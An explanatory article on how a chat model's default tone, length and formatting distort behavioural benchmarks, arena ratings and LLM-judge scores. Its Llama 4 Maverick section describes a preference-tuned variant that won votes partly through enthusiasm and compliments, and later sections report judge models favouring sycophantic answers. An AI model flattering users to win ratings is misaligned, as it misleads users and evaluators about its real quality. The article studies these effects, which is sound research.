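# Default conversational register as a confound in behavioural benchmarks for language models

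## Conversational register and how it distorts a score

Default conversational register is the style a chat model uses when the prompt doesn't ask for a different one. Some models write long, warm replies with headings and bold type, others write two dry sentences, and a few make jokes. This style can distort scores on behavioural benchmarks, which developers and researchers use to compare models. These benchmarks are sets of questions or scenarios meant to measure how a model tends to act, such as whether it tells the truth or flatters the user, rather than what it knows. A person or another language model has to score the answers, and may reward the style along with the behaviour. One model can then look more honest or more helpful than another because of its tone.

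### Register, dialect and personality

Linguists use *register* to mean variation in language according to situation. A doctor describes an illness one way to a colleague and another way to a frightened patient. Dialect depends on the speaker, so a doctor from Glasgow has the same accent in both conversations. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) follows the linguists Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad in tracing a register to situational factors such as purpose, audience and mode (speech or writing). Each register has its own typical frequencies of words and constructions, so a factually correct text can still sound wrong to a reader. The paper compares seven open models with human writers in five registers, from casual conversation to news reports. All seven deviated from the human pattern, and the model closest to it varied by register.

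A chat model fits the definition awkwardly. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) explains that linguists use the word *style* for the language habits of one person or group. A model that talks the same way about a tax form and a funeral has a style in that sense more than a register. "Default register" is still a useful phrase, because chat models can usually change their manner on request, and the default is the manner they use without such a request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) make the same distinction for opinions. They define default behaviour as the response to a neutrally framed prompt with no earlier conversation, and distinguish it from steerability, a model's ability to take up another view when a user tells it to.

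Register is also distinct from content, meaning what the answer says or does. An OpenAI help page illustrates the difference with sample ChatGPT answers to the same question in seven selectable styles. Asked whether ants farm fungi, ChatGPT says yes in all seven. The "Efficient" answer describes the process in four flat sentences, while the "Cynical" one gives much the same facts and adds a jab at people who cannot keep a houseplant alive. OpenAI calls these settings personalities and states that they do not change what ChatGPT can do or which safety rules it follows. *Register* is a safer word for tone alone, because "personality" ordinarily includes how candid or cautious someone is, which a behavioural benchmark may set out to measure.

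Even on that page, the separation is not quite complete. To the question of whether one could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket, the default answer is "Technically… maybe" and the "Candid" answer is "not really", which is a slightly different verdict.

### Where a default comes from

After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further on human preferences. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then train the chat model to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

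Annotators have preferences about how an answer is presented, though these are often mild. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a widely used training collection. When only one of the two answers had list-style formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

Training can turn a taste of that size into something close to a fixed habit. The usual objective rewards high scores and penalises straying from the starting model. As Dierking and colleagues set out, the best possible policy under it gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ the probability

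$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the pressure of training, which grows as the penalty weakens. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reward model has absorbed the taste for lists exactly. A list then scores 0.64 higher than prose, 0.64 being the natural logarithm of the odds 65.5 to 34.5. Suppose too that the starting model writes lists half the time. With $\beta = 1$ the trained model writes them 65.5% of the time, just as often as annotators prefer them. With $\beta = 5$ the figure is 96%, and with $\beta = 10$ it is 99.8%. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) makes the point with synonyms: where people have no strong preference between two words, the optimal policy would still pick one of them nearly all the time.

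This result is about an ideal optimum. Dierking and colleagues confirmed the tendency experimentally for cultural values, but only in models trained toward one side, and they did not study tone. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence that chat models have stable manners in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. They trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models had written an answer, and it was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a second group, of four smaller open models, accuracy was 96.3%. It fell only to 93.0% when the prompt required one short paragraph, and to 91.4% when it required plain text. The models therefore differ recognisably in much more than length and formatting.

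A model's default register can be stable and still change with an update, because it is partly a product decision. OpenAI announced GPT-5.1 Instant as "warmer by default and more conversational", and Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that a later default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, would use fewer gratuitous emoji. Anyone who runs a benchmark before and after such an update is comparing models that differ in register as well as in other ways.

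### From votes to a rating

An *item* is one question, scenario or prompt in a benchmark, and the rule for scoring it. Some items have a right answer that a program can check, but many behavioural items do not, so a human or machine *judge* reads and scores the answers.

Judges often use *pairwise comparison*, choosing the better of two answers to the same prompt. Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, made the method popular. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes before learning which models they were. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that they chose pairs because a crowd of strangers cannot easily share one marking scheme, while anyone can say which of two answers they like more. However, voters do not have to give a reason for their choice. When a language model is the judge, the reasons are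 hardly clearer. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, point out that such a judge adds two sources of distortion to a benchmark, the wording of its instructions and its own unstated preferences.

The simplest summary of many comparisons is the *win rate*, the share that a model wins. In AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark, the tested model and a fixed baseline model answer the same 805 instructions, and a judge model estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). A model compared with itself scores 50%.

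On a site like Arena the opponents vary, and a raw win rate then misleads. A model that has met only weak opponents will look strong, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes. Arena's *FAQ* names the remedy, the *Bradley–Terry model*, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons and which, according to *AutoEval Done Right* (2024), also serves chess and Go federations for ranking players. It gives every model one number, its strength $s$, and assumes that

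$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Two models of equal strength each have an even chance of winning a vote, and the chance depends only on the difference between their strengths. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes at once, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. Two models that have never been compared directly can still be ranked if a chain of shared opponents links them.

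Leaderboards usually rescale the strengths to make them easier to read. In *What Wins a Vote?*, a study of Compar:IA, the French government's counterpart to Arena, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) centre the ratings on 1000 and scale them so that a 400-point gap means tenfold odds of winning. A 100-point gap then means a win rate of about 64%. The formula has no term for truth, helpfulness or tone, so a model's strength depends only on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues note that arena rankings measure preference and do not directly measure accuracy.

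### Why more items do not help

A small equation shows how register gets into the score. It simplifies one that Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* gives for any nuisance that affects many items at once:

$$Y_{ij} = \theta_i + \gamma_j R_i + z_{ij}$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is the result of model $i$ on item $j$, and $\theta_i$ is the target behaviour that the benchmark is meant to measure. $R_i$ is the model's register, for instance how much it jokes. $\gamma_j$ is how much item $j$ rewards that register, and it can be negative. The noise $z_{ij}$ includes all accidental effects, such as an unlucky phrasing or a tired judge.

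Averaging over $n$ items shrinks the noise in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, because random errors cancel. The register term becomes $R_i$ times the average of the $\gamma_j$, which does not shrink as more items of the same kind are added. The difference between two models' scores is therefore the difference in their behaviour, plus the difference in their registers times the average reward for register, plus the remaining noise. Register drops out if the two models have the same register or if the average reward for register is zero.

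An invented example puts numbers on this. Two models behave equally well, and the only difference is that one of them jokes. Judges like the jokes when the prompt is light-hearted, so the joking model wins 60% of those items. On serious prompts the jokes grate, and it wins 35%. A fair score would be 50%. What the joking model gets depends on the mix of items:

| Light-hearted items | Serious items | Joking model's win rate | Equivalent rating gap |
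|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 60% | +70 |
| 80% | 20% | 55% | +35 |
| 60% | 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 80% | 40% | −70 |
| 0% | 100% | 35% | −108 |

With an 80/20 mix, the joking model's win rate is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 35 = 55 percent. This gives it a lead of 35 rating points, and a reader of the leaderboard would take it for the better model. On 100 items, the lead would be unconvincing because chance alone moves the win rate by about five points in either direction. On 10,000 items, chance moves it by only half a point, so the larger benchmark makes readers more confident in the false conclusion that the joking model is better.

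The 60/40 mix is treacherous in another way. The win rate is a fair 50%, and an analyst who looked for an average effect of joking over the whole benchmark would find none. Yet judges favour the joking model by ten points on every light-hearted item and mark it down by fifteen on every serious one. The balance is an accident of the mix. If somebody later drops the playful prompts to get a "hard" subset, the joking model sinks, though its behaviour has not changed. (A designer can also aim for such a balance on purpose, which is the idea behind counterbalancing.)

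The equation oversimplifies by giving each model a single register for all items, when real models adapt somewhat. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) summarises earlier stylistic measurements in which every model shifted away from human writing overall, with further shifts specific to each genre. If the joking model stopped joking on serious prompts and won half of them, it would score 58% with the 80/20 mix. The extra three points may not be distortion, since knowing when to stop joking arguably deserves credit.

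### Confound and mediator

Writers on this subject call register both a confounder and a mediator, and each term is right for a different question. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang imagine an accurate but terse model and a rival that is weaker on substance but writes long, flowery, well-formatted answers. They treat length and formatting as confounders, but concede that the definition of a confounder is partly "up to our interpretation". Dubois and colleagues also call length a confounder, but label it an "undesirable mediator" in their causal diagram.

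If the question is why people vote for a model, answer length is a *mediator*, a variable through which a cause acts. Training gives the model a habit of writing long answers, and voters favour the model because they like those answers. The effect is real, and a company choosing a chatbot for its customers might want the score to include all of it, because the customers will get the long answers too.

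Suppose model A outscores model B in a vote, and someone infers that A is more honest. Register is a *confound* here because it also affects the score and differs between A and B. Stanford AIMS Lab defines a valid evaluation as one in which the attribute to be measured exists and variation in it causes the variation in scores. If tone produced the gap between A and B, the gap is not evidence that A is more honest, even if the votes were real.

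Because they treat length as a mediator, Dubois and colleagues ask which output the judge would prefer if both had the same length. Length correction is meant to answer that question. But adjusting for a mediator gives misleading results when something else affects both the mediator and the vote. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better. A statistical correction based only on length will also remove some of the difference in quality.

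### The argument for correction

The case for removing register from a score rests on three premises:

1. Register moves scores.
2. Register is not part of the behaviour that the benchmark is meant to measure.
3. Analysts can separate the effect of register from the effect of content.

If all three assumptions hold, a corrected score is a better guide to behaviour than a raw one. If the second fails, correction removes part of what the benchmark was meant to measure, and if the third fails, the corrected score can't be interpreted. None of the three is safe to assume, so the following sections test each against the evidence.

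When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the French ratings for formatting, length and features of language such as variety of vocabulary, 36 of 116 models moved by ten ranks or more. The ranking therefore depends substantially on the adjustment, but this does not by itself show that presentation caused the votes, since an answer with more headings may also have been better.

Whether the second premise holds depends on what the benchmark measures. It seems to hold for honesty, because a friendly tone doesn't make a statement any truer. It is less certain for helpfulness. Someone who has just lost a parent and asks how to arrange a funeral gets more help from a gentle answer than from a brisk one with the same facts. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French arena and its data, acknowledges that bias from answer style is difficult to separate from users' real preferences.

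The third may be the hardest. A program can count words and bold phrases, but warmth and irony are harder to measure, and Stanford AIMS Lab warns that a single benchmark cannot separate the effect of an unmeasured nuisance factor from that of the target. Style and content may not be fully separable anyway. When Sun and colleagues had another language model rephrase or translate the answers, their classifier still identified the source more than 90% of the time. Part of what makes a model recognisable is the content it includes, which rewording does not remove.

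## Which tones win which questions in chat comparisons

Arena's votes are the most direct evidence on tone. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues published *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which examined whether emotionally expressive answers do better on the leaderboard. They used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to label the chatbot's side of each conversation as very positive (extremely enthusiastic), positive (friendly and supportive), neutral (calm and factual), negative (slightly dismissive or mildly critical) or very negative (angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive). They told Gemini to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject, so a calm account of a famine should count as neutral.

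Chen and colleagues then worked out how often each tone beat each of the others. Each row below gives the percentage of votes that an answer in that tone won:

| Tone of the answer | vs very negative | vs negative | vs neutral | vs positive | vs very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65 | 54 | 40 | 43 |
| Negative | 35 | – | 36 | 29 | 22 |
| Neutral | 46 | 64 | – | 41 | 36 |
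| Positive | 60 | 71 | 59 | – | 45 |
| Very positive | 57 | 78 | 64 | 55 | – |

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These are raw win rates, so if the better models also happen to be more cheerful, some of those wins are due to something other than tone.

To separate the effect of tone from that of length and formatting, Chen and colleagues added all three, along with emoji count, to the Bradley–Terry model. A positive coefficient means that a feature is associated with winning after allowing for the strength of both competitors. The coefficients were +0.029 for very positive answers, +0.015 for positive, −0.026 for neutral and −0.043 for negative. The preference for warmth therefore survives, but it is smaller than in the model without length and formatting, where the coefficients were +0.042 for very positive answers and −0.046 for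 neutral. Roughly a third of the apparent bonus for enthusiasm, and over two fifths of the penalty for neutrality, was associated with longer and more heavily formatted answers.

Among answers with the same tone, the number of emojis had almost no relationship to votes (coefficient −0.004). Adjusting for all these features lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking and raised the plainer Claude 3.7.

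### When sarcasm wins

Very negative answers, shown in the top row of the table, do better than they would if voters simply liked warmth. They beat mildly negative answers, which lose to every other tone, 65% of the time, and they beat neutral answers 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues trace this to prompts such as "Roast me" or "Make fun of me". A user who types that wants to be insulted, so gentle teasing and a compliment don't satisfy the request.

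Such prompts could produce the 54%. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a very negative answer beats a neutral one 80% of the time when the user has asked for a roast and 20% of the time otherwise. The overall rate would be 54% if 57% of these pairs came from roast prompts. That share is plausible even if roasts are rare on the site, because chatbots seldom turn sarcastic unless asked.

The coefficient for very negative answers was −0.003, as close to zero as the one for emojis. This could mean that sarcasm has no effect on votes, but if the roast explanation is right, the coefficient is an average of large effects in opposite directions, like those of the invented joking model on light-hearted and serious prompts.

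The explanation is likely but untested, since Chen and colleagues did not report win rates separately for roast prompts and other prompts. It also concerns default register only indirectly. A sarcastic answer to "Roast me" uses the register the user requested, while the losing model's default is so strong that it stays friendly even when asked not to be. Voters who mark that model down are partly judging whether it followed an instruction, which a helpfulness benchmark ought to count.

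The result for mildly negative answers is also uncertain, because "slightly dismissive" could describe a refusal as well as a tone. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) estimates that refusing a request lowers an answer's win rate on Arena by 31 percentage points. If Gemini labelled some refusals "negative", part of the apparent penalty for a negative tone is a penalty for not answering.

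### Which traits votes favour

Five labels are a coarse measure of tone. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) introduces a toolkit that tests 40 traits separately, including politeness, humour and enthusiasm. The toolkit takes pairs of answers that people have already voted on. For each trait, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash in the main experiments) picks the answer that shows more of it, or reports that the trait does not distinguish the two. The toolkit then compares those picks with the votes.

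Let $N$ be the number of pairs, $a$ the number in which the vote went to the answer with more of the trait, and $d$ the number in which it went to the other one. The main measure, *strength*, is the product of two quantities:

$$\text{strength} = \underbrace{\frac{a+d}{N}}_{\text{relevance}} \times \underbrace{\frac{a-d}{a+d}}_{\kappa} = \frac{a-d}{N}$$

Strength is relevance multiplied by Cohen's kappa. Relevance is the share of pairs that the trait distinguishes, and kappa is a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, with chance set here at 50%. Strength runs from −1 to 1, and a value near zero means either that the trait rarely comes up or that voters are indifferent to it.

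Findeis and colleagues applied this to 10,000 English Arena conversations from summer 2024 and to two research collections, MultiPref and PRISM. In MultiPref, experts and non-experts judged the same pairs. PRISM consists of conversations about controversial and value-laden subjects. The win rates below follow from the published kappas.

| The answer that is or has… | Arena pairs it distinguishes | Share of those it won | Strength, Arena | Strength, MultiPref | Strength, PRISM |
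|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| more verbose | 96% | 58% | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| more structured formatting | 71% | 62% | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| more polite | 42% | 51% | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| friendlier in tone | 36% | 53% | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| more enthusiastic | 18% | 59% | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| more casual language | 12% | 60% | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| more humour | 5% | 69% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

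Verbosity gives a modest advantage in almost every pair, while humour gives a large one in about one pair in twenty, so verbosity affects a model's overall rating far more. Humour could matter more in a benchmark whose prompts invite jokes, but readers could not infer that from a strength of 0.02.

Politeness had little effect on Arena but clearly helped in the other two collections. Casual language helped slightly on Arena and hurt in PRISM. The subject of the conversation may explain some of these differences, since people asking about abortion or religion might well want more formality than people trying out a new chatbot. But the voters and the competing models also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the subject.

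Findeis and colleagues compared three writing tasks within Arena and found that the same trait could help in one and hurt in another. Formal language had a strength of +0.14 when users wanted a CV or cover letter and −0.08 when they wanted a professional email. Greater length helped with songs (+0.20) and CVs (+0.16) but not with emails (−0.03), where more concise answers had the advantage. These traits were among the five, out of 40, that varied most between tasks, and each task covered only a small part of the data, so chance has probably exaggerated the gaps. Similarly, *HumT DumT* (2025) found that people preferred less human-like answers overall but more human-like ones in reply to greetings.

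As with the French ratings, these correlations may partly reflect better content. On Arena, the more factually correct answer also tended to win (strength 0.11), and Gemini's judgments of correctness tended to agree with its judgments of length and formatting.

### How much is known about humour

Direct evidence on humour is thin. The Arena figure in the table rests on roughly 500 pairs of answers and on Gemini's narrow criterion for humour. When Findeis and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Chat with the older GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels showed almost no difference in humour (0.03), while Claude Haiku 4.5's labels showed the newer model to be much funnier (0.46). Had Claude labelled the Arena votes, humour might have distinguished many more pairs, and the 69% win rate could have been quite different. The researchers checked ten traits against human labels, but not humour.

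Movva and colleagues made a second estimate without listing traits in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to find recurring differences between paired answers, and had a language model describe each difference in words. Another model then labelled 10,000 pairs in each of several collections for a selection of these differences. Finally, they estimated how each selected difference affected the win rate, holding length constant.

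Making a flippant joke instead of giving substantive advice raised the win rate on Arena and among Reddit's human-written answers, but lowered it in HH-RLHF, a collection Anthropic made to train assistants to be helpful and harmless. Arena's voters also strongly preferred an informal, expressive tone, but in PRISM it was the most disliked of the features compared.

Humour therefore seems to help in some settings and hurt in others. But replacing advice with a joke changes an answer's content as well as its tone, and the HH-RLHF annotators may have objected to the missing advice rather than the joke. Neither analysis added a joke to a complete answer without changing anything else.

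There is more research on which jokes people find funny, but that is a different question. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) collected 2,543 comparisons of machine-written one-liners from visitors to a site called Humor Arena. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people judged 60 pairs of jokes and all agreed on only 31.7% of them, compared with the 25% expected if each had chosen between the two jokes at random. Tastes in humour vary so much that even a well-measured average effect of joking would be little help in predicting how a particular voter will react.

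### The Llama 4 Maverick case

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. In its launch announcement, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced, Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second on the leaderboard, but Meta had released a different version for download. When Arena tested the released version, it ranked 32nd as of 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement that Willison also quoted, Arena said Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and announced a change to its policies.

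Findeis and colleagues gave the same prompts to the released version and compared its responses with those published answers. The experimental version was more verbose (strength 0.97), more enthusiastic (0.95) and friendlier (0.92). A strength of 0.95 means that it was the more enthusiastic of the two in at least 95% of pairs. It also used more bold type, more casual language and more compliments to the user.

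The case shows that a developer can change a model's default register almost completely, and that the chattier version ranked thirty places higher. It doesn't establish how many of those places came from register, because Meta tuned the experimental version for human preference, and such tuning may change what a model says as well as its tone. The released version kept more strictly to the output format that users requested (a strength of 0.14 in its favour), which is some sign that the tuning changed more than tone.

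Arena's style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, lowered the experimental version only from second to fifth, The Decoder reported. Its remaining lead over the released version might have come from better answers, or from enthusiasm and flattery that style control doesn't measure. The adjustment for tone by Chen and colleagues also lowered its ranking, which suggests that register outside length and formatting played some part. The thirty-place gap also makes the difference look larger than it was, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly the same score.

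### Differences between voters

A register that most voters prefer can still put off a sizeable minority. Movva and colleagues measured this in Community Alignment, a dataset in which many annotators had rated enough conversations to estimate their individual preferences. Overall, annotators strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. No other feature divided annotators as much. Giving each annotator an individual weight for this feature slightly improved predictions of their later choices.

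People also differ in how much they value length. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared participants' ratings of answers with their requests in other conversations, and found that those who more often asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. The priorities they stated in a survey added no detectable information beyond these requests. Expertise may also matter. Findeis and colleagues found that verbosity in MultiPref had a strength of about 0.31 among experts and 0.37 among non-experts.

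*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 active Arena users and compared each ranking with the overall one. With the Bradley–Terry model, the average correlation was 0.04, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan conclude that the public leaderboard is misleading for most users.

That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The users had submitted 59 different queries on average and the dataset covers 20 models, so if each query led to one vote between two models, a typical user saw each model about six times. With so few contests, personal rankings would look disordered even if everyone had the same taste. If one model truly won 60% of its contests and another won 40%, the weaker model would win at least as many as the stronger one about a third of the time over six contests each.

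The choice of formula also matters a great deal. When Gârbacea and colleagues used Elo ratings, a chess system that adjusts scores a little after each contest, the average correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.43. The votes were the same, so users' tastes cannot explain the change. The researchers also predicted users' personal ratings from their topics and writing style. Compared with a simple average, this reduced error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry. However, they tested the predictions on only 18 users and chose the model's design based on its results for those same users. The study suggests that tastes vary, but it does not reliably measure how much, and it did not examine the register of the answers.

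A larger sample comes from HUMAINE, a project of Prolific, a company that recruits people for research. Participants talk to two anonymous models about a subject of their choice, rate them on four dimensions, including communication style, and pick an overall winner. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models, cast by people in Britain and the United States up to June 2026. Prolific reports that demographics explained only about 1% of the variation, though this figure strictly describes how much people wrote in their comments. The link between demographic group and style of judgement was also very weak.

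People varied far more in how they reached their verdicts. Prolific sorted votes by how the four ratings lined up with the overall choice. In about 42% of votes, nearly all the ratings agreed with the choice, while in others the choice followed one or two of them, as when someone preferred the friendlier answer although it had accomplished less. A model's share of wins against the same rival differed by 25 to 40 percentage points between patterns. Part of that difference is circular, because the patterns come from the ratings, and a model with a pleasant style will do well among votes decided by style. Better evidence that people differ consistently is that those who had shown a pattern once were 2.7 times as likely as chance to show it again with different models and topics.

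HUMAINE's results also contradict Arena's on length. Longer answers won slightly less often than shorter ones on HUMAINE, whereas on Arena length helped more than any other feature Chen and colleagues measured. Flattery helped a little on HUMAINE. Between models of equal strength, an answer one standard deviation more flattering than its rival would win about 53% of the time. The two projects differ in their voters, models and dates, so it's hard to say which difference reversed the effect of length. A correction estimated on one site may therefore be wrong for another.

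Small personal differences can still add up to a visible change in a ranking. Prolific found that models it classed as strong on style, including Claude Opus, ranked three to four places higher among British participants than among Americans. Some models strong on substance did better in the United States.

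## What automated judges reward when the content is the same

When people vote on real answers, it is hard to tell whether the friendlier answer won because it was friendlier or because it was better. Researchers can test this directly when the judge is a language model, by rewriting an answer in a different register while keeping the content the same, then having the model compare the two versions. If its judgments depend only on content, the result should be a tie.

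*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) sets out the equivalent requirement for judges that award scores. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a change to an answer's tone, confidence or attribution that leaves its facts and logic alone. An unbiased judge then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[s(\mathcal{T}(x))] = \mathbb{E}[s(x)]$$

where $s(x)$ is the score for input $x$. Individual scores may wobble, but the average should not move.

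For a judge that compares two answers, the usual summary is a signed bias score:

$$b = P(\text{prefers register 1}) - P(\text{prefers register 2})$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. A judge that picks the formatted version of an answer in 70% of pairs, picks the plain one in 10% and calls the rest ties has a score of +0.60 for formatting. If a judge never calls a tie, a score of +0.76 means the formatted version wins 88 times in 100, which would put it about 350 points ahead on the rating scale where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Real models also differ in content, so formatting would decide fewer comparisons between them.

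### Formatting and length in five judges

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judge models on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, which chat sites display as headings, bullets and bold type. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the pairs, using 50 questions on five topics. Each judge saw every pair in both orders to cancel out any bias toward the first answer. Another 50 pairs each contrasted a short answer with a longer one that elaborated without adding facts.

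| Judge | Markdown, all topics | Maths | Coding | Factual questions | Following instructions | Creative writing | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.25 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.40 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +1.00 | +0.50 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.55 | +0.10 | +0.44 |
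| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.15 | +0.40 | +0.35 | −0.45 | −0.04 |

Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown. GPT-4o's near-neutral overall score of +0.10 averages a preference for markdown on factual questions and a preference for prose in creative writing. Each topic has only ten questions, so the figure for any one topic could easily be off by 0.2 or 0.3. Still, all five judges favoured markdown least in creative writing.

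A preference for markdown need not be a bias, because headings and numbered steps can make a mathematical answer easier to follow. Soumik concedes that judges may be responding to this. To check, Soumik and a volunteer compared the two versions in 30 pairs themselves, and chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Soumik concludes that all the judges except GPT-4o are biased, because people do not share their preference.

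The human data in that comparison are weak. The two annotators agreed on only 53% of the pairs, and one of them had designed the experiment. A third picked the first answer every time, and Soumik discarded those choices. The margin of error is about 13 percentage points, which puts Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% well outside it and Llama's 73% only just outside. The check also pooled all the topics, so people may well prefer markdown in mathematics, as the judges do.

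The judges disagreed about length. Llama and both Gemini models preferred the longer answer, while GPT-4o and Claude leaned slightly towards the shorter one. With 50 pairs, those two small negative scores are compatible with no preference, but the gap between Llama and Claude is too wide to be due to chance. The paper's list of main claims still includes the claim that all five judges preferred the shorter answer, which was the result before Soumik corrected the scoring. The original scoring assumed that the longer answer was always in the same position, but it was in the other position in 16 of the 50 pairs.

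All five judges distinguished complete answers from truncated ones. When Soumik cut 25 long answers to about 40% of their length, each judge preferred the full version at least 88% of the time. Llama and the Gemini models therefore reward both completeness and length that adds no content.

Soumik ran these tests between April and June 2025. They cover only length and markdown, not warmth, humour or formality. Even judges from the same period disagreed so much that anyone using a newer judge needs to rerun the pairs.

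### What newer tests add

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports an even stronger preference in GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o. When two answers had the same content, it chose the more elaborate one 100% of the time, and it chose markdown answers just as consistently. But it marked answers down when the extra length was obvious filler, so it seems to reward text that looks substantial, which a simple word count would not measure. The paper also fitted a length coefficient for each of fifteen judges. Llama, Qwen, Gemini and DeepSeek models favoured elaboration, while Claude Haiku leaned against it. Claude Sonnet 4 also leaned slightly against it in Soumik's test.

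One large study seems to contradict all this. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MT-Bench, a collection of answer pairs that people have already compared. For every judge, they found a correlation below 0.011 between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. They conclude that the bias toward length is now small, at least with the one set of judging instructions they used.

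But the 21 judges include GPT-4o-mini and all five that Soumik tested, and several of these showed strong preferences on the controlled pairs. Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.001 on MT-Bench but a bias score of +0.44 for longer answers. GPT-4o-mini had a correlation of 0.010 but chose the elaborate answer every time when the content was equal. The difference in method probably explains this. MT-Bench answers differ in quality as well as length, and a longer answer may be more thorough on one question and rambling on the next. The correlation across all of them can therefore be near zero even if the judge always gives some credit for extra length. The controlled pairs keep the content the same, so they are better evidence about the judge.

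*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that length also swayed all five of the 2026 language-model judges it tested, although the older tendency to favour whichever answer came first had almost disappeared. Emotional tone swayed the judges too, but the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in whether a change of tone reversed the verdict, so some rewrites reversed nearly every judge's verdict and others almost none. An average bias score for tone would therefore poorly predict its effect on a particular set of items.

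### Where judges and people disagree

A judge's preference is more worrying if people don't share it. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared judges' preferences with people's for five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they collected 100 queries and used a language model to produce two answers to each that differed mainly in that feature, using a double-rewriting method called RATE (described in a later section). For a question on the benefits of exercise, the version with jargon uses the term "adipocyte lipolysis" where the plain one mentions a healthy body weight. Three people compared each pair, and their majority choice served as the reference.

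The researchers then had four reward models and three chat models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judge the pairs. They measured *skew*, the share of pairs in which a model preferred the version with more of the feature, and *miscalibration*, the share in which it disagreed with the human majority. Choosing at random would give about 50% on both.

Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed more than half the time. The chat models chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. If one of these chat models scored a helpfulness benchmark, a flattering model would gain points that human readers would not give it.

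The exception was lists, which the reward models preferred about as often as people did, disagreeing with the majority on only about 15% of pairs. This is hard to reconcile with Soumik's finding that two annotators hardly cared about markdown. Bharadwaj and colleagues had far more annotators, but they compared lists, rather than full markdown, with prose, and used short questions from Arena. Readers may simply want lists in answers to questions like those.

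Two of the five features, agreement and vagueness, change content as well as register. One query asks whether modern art is "just lazy", and an answer that agrees makes a different claim from one that doesn't. A vague answer leaves out specifics that the other answer contains. The comparisons for length, lists and jargon come closer to keeping content the same.

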